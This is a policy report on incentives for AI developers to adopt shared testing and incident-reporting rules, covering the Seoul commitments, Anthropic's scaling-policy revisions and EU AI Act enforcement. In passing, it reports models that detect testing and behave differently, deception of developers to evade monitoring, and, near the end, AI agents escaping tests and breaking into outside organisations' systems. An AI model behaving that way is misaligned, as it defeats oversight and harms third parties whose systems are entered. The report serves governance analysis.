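# Deadlines and incentives for getting AI developers to adopt shared testing and reporting rules

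## What a shared protocol asks of an AI developer, and why few adopt one unprompted

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how to test their models and what to tell outsiders about the results. Since about 2023, governments and industry groups have tried to replace these individual practices with shared protocols, which are rules on testing or reporting meant to apply to several developers at once. Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because they are the most likely to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The rules include both voluntary pledges and statutes.

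The rules proposed for AI developers have become similar in content. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of them: six bills from American states, the European Union's code of practice, a pledge that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. A developer can meet the first two duties with a document, but testing a model properly and telling a regulator when something has gone wrong take much more work.

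### Testing and reporting

A testing protocol specifies which dangers a developer must look for in a model, how thoroughly and when it must look, and who checks the work. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a detailed example. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before a signatory puts one of the most advanced models on the market, it lists the serious risks the model might pose and analyses each of them, partly by testing the model. It then judges the results against criteria it wrote down beforehand. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

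The main tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. A careless test can miss these abilities, because a model that fails a task at first may manage it with better tools. The code therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full ability. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists ways to do this, including more computing time per answer, software tools, better prompts and further training. The effort has to match what a plausible attacker could do.

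Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators and give them deep access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a developer may skip outside evaluation if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

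According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because such tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The same report warns that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a test that finds no danger is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

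A reporting protocol lays down which events a developer must disclose, to whom, how soon and in what detail. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, has a simple one, and the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

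- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass (the law defines such a risk by more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident);
- loss of control over a model, where someone dies or suffers injury;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, again where someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

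So the theft of a model's weights does not trigger the duty to report if nobody gets hurt. The report is also short. It includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public has no right to see the report under the state's public records law.

The European code is more demanding. According to CSIS, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the developer must analyse the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

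### What adoption costs

The first drawback is delay. A developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues point out. New models appear every few weeks, so this is probably the drawback that executives fear most.

Staff time is easier to observe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In the first, in March 2026, one evaluator from METR spent three weeks probing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both assessments took few evaluator hours. The developer may also have to vet the visitors, supply secure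 devices and workrooms, and take engineers and lawyers off other tasks, though much of this overlaps with what it does for any new employee. The relative burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations are qualified. Charnock and colleagues expect the value of finding serious flaws to far outweigh these burdens, but they favour such assessments and offer no figures.

Developers worry more about disclosing secrets. An evaluator working on site learns how the company trains its models and may overhear information unrelated to the assessment. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Published documents pose a smaller risk. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, lets a developer redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full version for five years.

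Developers also worry about legal exposure. An outside evaluator's findings can end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. SB 53 creates a subtler risk by forbidding a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own safety framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The more precise the promises in a framework, the easier it becomes to show that the company broke one. The European code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision meant to ease this kind of fear.

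Skipping the tests also costs money. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident brought it "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that catches such a flaw early saves money, so the net cost of adoption is what remains after subtracting that saving.

### The collective problem

Much of the benefit of a developer's testing goes to others. When a model causes harm, the victims and other AI companies each bear a large part of the loss, so every developer is better off if all of them test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as the kind of event that can set back a whole industry, including its safer firms.

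The costs, by contrast, fall on whoever tests. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careless one makes the same safety claims while spending less. Voluntary scrutiny can make this worse because it exposes flaws only in the developers that agree to it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that two developers compete, and that testing costs each of them $15 million in staff, fees and lawyers. If only one tests, it releases later and loses $25 million in sales to the other. If both test, neither loses sales, and each gains $30 million because the public trusts the industry more. The table shows the first developer's result in millions of dollars.

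| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | +15 | −40 |
| Developer does not test | +25 | 0 |

The two developers face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The first earns more by not testing, whatever its rival does. It earns 25 instead of 15 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of −40 if the rival doesn't. The rival has the same incentive, so neither tests and both earn 0, when each would have earned 15 if both had tested.

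Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. But developers have mainly adopted the measures that cost them least. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access that any ordinary user has. According to CSIS, early versions of New York's frontier AI law and an amended version of SB 53 would have required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators dropped both requirements before the final text amid industry opposition. Cost is one possible reason that deep outside assessment has lagged behind published frameworks. Another is that few organisations are qualified to do it.

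### Five kinds of pressure

Governments and others who want wider adoption try to change the sums in that table. Their means fall into five kinds.

- **Dates.** A deadline turns "not yet" into a visible refusal. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission could start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, after a year's grace, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out. Developers knew for that whole year when the waiting would end.
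- **Benefits reserved to adopters.** Signatories of the European code get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though the text adds that signing is not conclusive evidence. A stronger benefit would be a legal shield against some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving one in return for shallow audits.
- **Penalties.** Fines are the plainest case, and legislators often shrink them on the way to a vote. The California Legislature cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million.
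- **Exclusion.** A developer that refuses loses access to a market, customer, contract or service it needs. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments demand audits before they buy AI services for high-stakes fields such as health and defence.
- **The threat of stricter law.** In spring 2026 a senior White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that the administration was studying an order to put powerful models through a process before release. The order of June created only a voluntary scheme. Around the same time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models in advance. CSIS reports both developments without claiming that one caused the other.

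The kinds overlap in practice, and whether a measure is a threat or an offer depends on what the developer was already entitled to.

### When adoption pays

A simple condition ties these pressures together. Let C be the cost of adopting a protocol, B the benefit reserved to adopters, p the chance that someone punishes a refusal, and L the loss to the developer if that happens. A developer that adopts ends up with B − C. One that refuses loses L with probability p, an average loss of p × L. Adopting is at least as good as refusing when B − C ≥ −(p × L), which is the same as:

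C ≤ B + p × L

For the lone tester in the table, C is $40 million. If B is $10 million and L is $300 million, perhaps the value of a large contract, the expected loss from punishment has to cover the remaining $30 million. It does so once p reaches 10%, since 10% of $300 million is $30 million. At 5%, the expected loss is only $15 million, so the developer refuses.

A government that cannot raise p above 5% can still close the gap by doubling L to $600 million, raising B to $25 million, or cutting C to $25 million, for instance with standard contracts and shared test methods. Any one of these changes is enough. A small fine cannot close the gap, because with L at $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, even certain punishment would raise the right-hand side only to $11 million. The same fine may be enough for a duty that costs little, such as filing a four-item incident report.

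Deadlines work mostly through p, the probability that refusing brings a penalty, which also depends on whether anyone can detect a refusal and would act on it. The threat of stricter law works poorly as such a penalty, because a new statute would bind the developers that adopted the protocol as well as those that refused. It therefore gives a company a reason to adopt only to the extent that the company's own refusal makes the statute more likely. When there are many developers, each may rely on the others to adopt the protocol and prevent the statute.

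The condition leaves out several things that influence real companies. A developer's reputation may win it customers if it submits to credible scrutiny, or lose it customers if the scrutiny finds problems. C also changes with what rivals do. In the table, the gap between testing and not testing shrinks from 40 to 10 once the other developer tests. The condition also ignores whether developers believe in the practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that his company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. Belief in the practice, rivalry and embarrassment over recent incidents could each explain part of that, and an outsider cannot separate them. The condition also treats adoption as a yes or a no, but a developer under pressure can sign and then give evaluators as little access as the wording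 allows.

This report applies the condition to eight cases, chosen because together they cover all five kinds of pressure, from a bare promise with a date to an order that cut off access to a developer's models. Six concern only AI, and the other two also draw on older industries, where the results of such pressure are already known.

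## The Seoul commitments and their publication deadline

The simplest of the eight cases is a voluntary promise with a deadline, a form that the White House accord of September 2026 also used. The British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the companies had almost nine months.

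Four more companies signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The UK government added names to the official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

### What a framework had to contain

Each framework centered on thresholds, the points at which a company would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated. The company had to explain how it chose them and give examples. Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

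The company also had to assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and check how close each came to a threshold. If a model reached a threshold, the company could continue only if it judged that safeguards would bring the risk back below it. Otherwise, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Much of this depended on the company's judgement. It set its own thresholds and interpreted its own test results, and it had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It could keep sensitive commercial details private. Its approach could "evolve", provided the company told the public what had changed and why. The text assigned nobody to check who had published, and it set no penalty for failing to publish.

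### Who published

Some companies had little left to do. The UK government wrote in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic had published its first in September 2023. According to a history by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by August 2024. That history is copied in Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*.

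METR also keeps the fullest list of who has published a framework. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA was not on the list, but it had published by March. The table combines that list with METR's later ones.

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework on METR's list in early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
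| Draft only in early 2025 | xAI |
| Framework by March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) therefore counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one, and no longer marks xAI's as a draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight signatories that broke the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

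The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reached a harsher count when it graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Its press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil some part of the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, breaks down the tracker's result as six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

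The two trackers' findings differ less than their totals suggest. METR lists ten of the original sixteen companies as publishers, and the Midas Project's full and partial passes also add up to ten. They differ in what they count as keeping the promise. METR lists Meta and xAI because each published a relevant document, while the Midas Project found that neither document met all of the company's commitments.

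### What the frameworks left out

In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds (all but Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's), nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: Anthropic's, G42's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published the main things they promised at Seoul, ten months after the deadline.

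Some frameworks also covered different risks from the ones the governments had in mind. Cohere's addresses malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR notes that the framework doesn't focus solely on catastrophic risk.

Even the fuller documents committed their companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make them.

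The state of the art explains only part of the low scores, because a company that copied its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Still, low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and aviation had decades to develop its methods.

### What lateness cost

The companies that missed the deadline got bad publicity, but none of the trackers records a fine, a lost contract or a withdrawn invitation. In the condition C ≤ B + p × L, the loss L from refusing was close to zero. The benefit B was weak too, because companies got most of their good publicity when they signed in May 2024. The Midas Project warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them.

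Some of them have continued to get bad publicity. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Mistral came last and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, both with failing grades. These grades shouldn't be treated as a penalty for missing the Seoul date, because the index covers many safety practices besides frameworks, and DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments, also failed. Meta, which the Midas Project had faulted, rose from sixth to fourth.

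### How companies revised their promises

Companies could still change their frameworks after publishing them. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all updated theirs in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments across the industry had become weaker without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. The Seoul text required companies to give such reasons in public, so a company that weakened a commitment without explanation broke its promise even if the new rule was defensible.

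Anthropic has documented the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy unusually well. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it once finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit. The next version, in October 2024, extended the limit to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, but the episode also shows how easily a company can change a rule it finds hard to keep.

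A much larger change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge. The company now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

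- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures. It will then hold back until its own measures are at least as good.

Suppose that Anthropic has built such a model without adequate safeguards, and that a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic's default under the old policy was to stop, but under the new one neither situation applies, so it has not promised to wait. A clarification in April 2026 confirmed that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

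Anthropic's reason is the collective problem described earlier. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

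Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic loosened its promise just as it was becoming more likely to have to add those safeguards or pause, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.

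Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had presented the old pledge as firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund trace this warning to a footnote. In 2023 the footnote applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version extended it to any case where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

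One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic could have said directly that the commitment was conditional, and that its employees had not described it that way in conversation. The critics have the stronger argument here, because version 2.2 put the pledge in its opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

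Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably, though they also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of these revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. The commitments that depend on competitors remain in an appendix.

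It is less clear whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul promise. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do, and version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that. But they had also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

### Did the date cause publication?

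The timing suggests that the deadline led companies to publish. METR compared the frameworks of three companies in August 2024, twelve by March 2025, and still twelve in December. More than three may have existed in August, so the rise may be less steep than it looks. But if companies had published whenever they were ready, new frameworks would probably have kept appearing after March. xAI's decision to release a draft also suggests that it was working to a deadline.

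But the companies that published may have intended to do so anyway. Anthropic published its framework eight months before Seoul, so the commitments cannot explain it. All twelve publishers were signatories, but companies already planning a framework were more likely to sign because they gave up little by promising one. Companies may also have published because of coming regulation. The European AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its code of practice relies on similar frameworks. METR's count did not rise around that date, but this is weak evidence against the law's influence, because companies can submit a framework to European officials without publishing it.

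Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had frameworks without any summit. Most of the other nine probably published when they did because of the deadline, and a few might not have published at all without it. Such weak pressure could work because a document takes little effort to produce, especially when the company decides what goes into it.

The deadline had far less influence on companies that missed it. NVIDIA published its framework within weeks, but the six signatories that had published none in early 2025 still had none on METR's later list. After the Paris summit, they faced no further date on which their failure to publish would attract attention.

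## The European code of practice and the law behind it

The governments at Seoul asked developers to publish safety frameworks but had no law to use against those that didn't. The European Union asked for similar frameworks in its voluntary code of practice, and it also had the AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

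The Act required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. The Act's duties on general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2025, so developers had 23 days to read the final code before the duties applied. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, which gave developers a year's grace.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a repost of the Commission's announcement, defines a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and whose training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for the most advanced models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.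 The code's transparency and copyright chapters are likewise for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few companies that build the most advanced ones.

### What the safety chapter requires

The cycle of listing risks, testing for them and adding safeguards is the middle part of a longer sequence:

1. **Notification.** The Act itself requires the developer to tell the Commission once it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models.
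2. **Framework.** The developer writes down how it will assess and reduce risks, including the points during development at which it will run lighter tests. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
3. **Identifying risks.** Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
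4. **Analysis and decision.** After testing, the developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and leaves a margin for error when it compares the results with its own criteria. It cannot release the model while a risk is too high.
5. **Security.** It protects the weights against theft, by its own staff as well as by outsiders.
6. **Model report.** By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough.
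7. **After release.** It monitors how people use the model, reports serious incidents and keeps the model report up to date.

The developer still chooses its own risk levels, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must now justify them to a regulator for each model. The regulator mostly has to take the developer's word for the results, though. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

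### What signatories got in return

The European Commission never set a formal deadline for signing. In its questions and answers, it says that companies may sign at any time but asks existing developers to do so before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office knows who intends to follow the code before the duties begin. The Commission also promised, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), to publish the list of signatories on 1 August. Developers could sign later, but journalists and customers would notice that their names were missing from the list.

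The code gave signatories a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. It also made supervision more predictable, because the Commission would concentrate on whether they were following the code. Nobody could carry out every measure within three weeks, so the AI Office would treat signatories that were still implementing them as acting in good faith.

Companies that did not sign the code had to show compliance in some other way and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggested a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code. It also warned that non-signatories might get more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, because officials would know less about what these companies were doing. That explanation is reasonable, though whether the closer scrutiny is a penalty depends on what a non-signatory was entitled to expect.

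A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, and it can reject a chapter if it gives up that chapter's benefits. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite companies to sign the new version.

The law reduces C in the condition C ≤ B + p × L. Suppose that following the code costs a developer $40 million, as in the earlier example, and that complying with the Act some other way would cost $35 million. If the company means to obey the law, it will spend at least $35 million either way, so signing costs it only $5 million extra. Less paperwork and fewer questions from officials could easily be worth that. For a purely voluntary promise like the one at Seoul, the benefits have to cover the whole $40 million.

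This reasoning only works for a company that expects the Commission to enforce the Act. The Commission could not impose fines during the first year, so signatories did not yet need good-faith treatment to avoid them. The offer therefore mattered mainly from August 2026, and developers had to judge in July 2025 whether enforcement would start on schedule.

### Who signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names. By September 2026 it had 21, with xAI listed separately. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and must show compliance with the rules on transparency and copyright by other means. The Commission does not explain the fall. Some companies may also have joined during that time, since companies can join or leave whenever they like.

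The fall in the number of signatories matters less than which companies signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all on the September list. Many of the others are small companies that build nothing near the frontier, so the safety chapter requires little or nothing of them, and whether they join or leave has little effect on safety. The European Commission says in a note on the start of enforcement that most developers of the most advanced models have signed and are carrying out the code.

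Mistral's signature is the most informative, because it signed the European code but by December 2025 had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Mistral is a French company and can hardly give up the European market, so it would have had to comply with the Act anyway, and it could share the full text of its framework with officials only. The three Chinese companies that missed the Seoul deadline are not on the list of signatories to the European code.

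Meta is the most important company to have refused to sign the code, as the news site TechBriefly reported in 2025. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that build products on them.

Kaplan's complaint about overreach is serious, because a code that explains a law should not add to it. But if he is right, refusing to sign only partly solves Meta's problem. A company that doesn't sign but carries out the suggested gap analysis still compares its practices with the code, including any parts that go further than the Act, so the code can influence it.

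In 2026 Meta did sign another code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission also offers as a way to comply with the Act. This code was much more popular. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, just before the marking duties began, and 266 by 18 November. Meta may have treated the two codes differently because marking an image as artificial costs little compared with a full safety programme and reveals little about how a company trains its models or where it gets its data, though it may also have had other reasons.

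### From a question to a fine

In the same note on enforcement, the Commission calls its informal discussions with developers, known as technical compliance dialogues, "a first tool of choice". It held them throughout the grace period and told developers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". A company that responds to the Commission may never face stronger measures.

If talking fails, the Act provides four formal steps. A law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq describes most of them.

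- **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission asks for documents or explanations. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and test it.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
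- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes. A company can also face a fine for obstructing one of the earlier steps.

For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum would be about $6 billion, roughly 6,000 times the largest penalty under California's SB 53. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, but it can hurt them more. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €50 million, it is 30% of that turnover.

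In the earlier example, a developer adopted the protocol only if its expected loss from punishment reached $30 million. With L at $6 billion, a 0.5% chance of the full fine is enough. The real deterrent is weaker, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when setting the fine, and a first offence would probably cost much less. The fine is also for breaching the Act, so Meta owes nothing for declining to sign the code.

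Having to withdraw a model from the European market could cost a developer more than any fine. Withdrawal would also hurt every European business that had built a product on the model, so the Commission would probably hesitate to order it unless the danger was obvious.

The AI Office also has to detect breaches, and it has limited means to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a channel for employees to report violations (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Employees may prove more useful than the panel, since they can see tests that a company leaves out of its model report.

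The Commission needed a legal right of access to models. In May 2026 it still depended on what companies were willing to offer, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. OpenAI had volunteered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met officials four or five times about its Mythos model, whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed governments, but had not agreed to give them access, even though it had signed the code.

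### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because the news outlets Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and MLex (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) had reported the requests by the 26th. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the last weekend of August.

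Developers of models had to answer the August requests. This is also easy to misread, because the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and a company may decline a simple request under the Act's separate rules for finished AI systems, such as chatbots. Mondaq's article calls requests to model developers legally binding, and Euractiv also reports a legal duty to reply. Mondaq's article treats ignoring a request as grounds for a fine, but Euractiv says that the Commission must first send a second request. A company that ignored an August request therefore probably had another chance to reply before it risked a fine.

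The AI Office sent two sets of questions. One set, about safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The office asked how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not contacted every developer, because it had already been in close discussion with some of them.

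The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The duty to publish had applied for a year and the Commission had supplied a template, so their failure to publish a proper summary is some of the best evidence on what a duty achieves without enforcement. Some of them may have had an excuse, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, but that does not explain why they also stayed out of the dialogues.

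The safety requests got a much better response. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied by early November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Answering a letter takes little effort, so the replies do not show that the threat of a fine can make a developer do something expensive.

### The summer's incidents

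The requests followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests. Soon after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. At the end of July, EU officials said both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, Euronext reported. The duty to report therefore seems to have worked in these two cases, even before the Commission could punish companies for failing to report.

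According to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the documents that the companies then handed over voluntarily did not satisfy the AI Office. The office sent both companies formal requests. Some lawyers doubt that it had the authority to do so, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests.

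Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The purpose of the law supports this reading, since an attack does the same harm to its victim whether or not the attacking model is on sale. However, the wording of the exemption gives the companies a respectable argument against it. If a court sided with them, some of the most alarming behaviour of 2026 would fall outside the Commission's powers. Developers would also have less reason to fear those powers before release, when most testing for dangerous capabilities happens.

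On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

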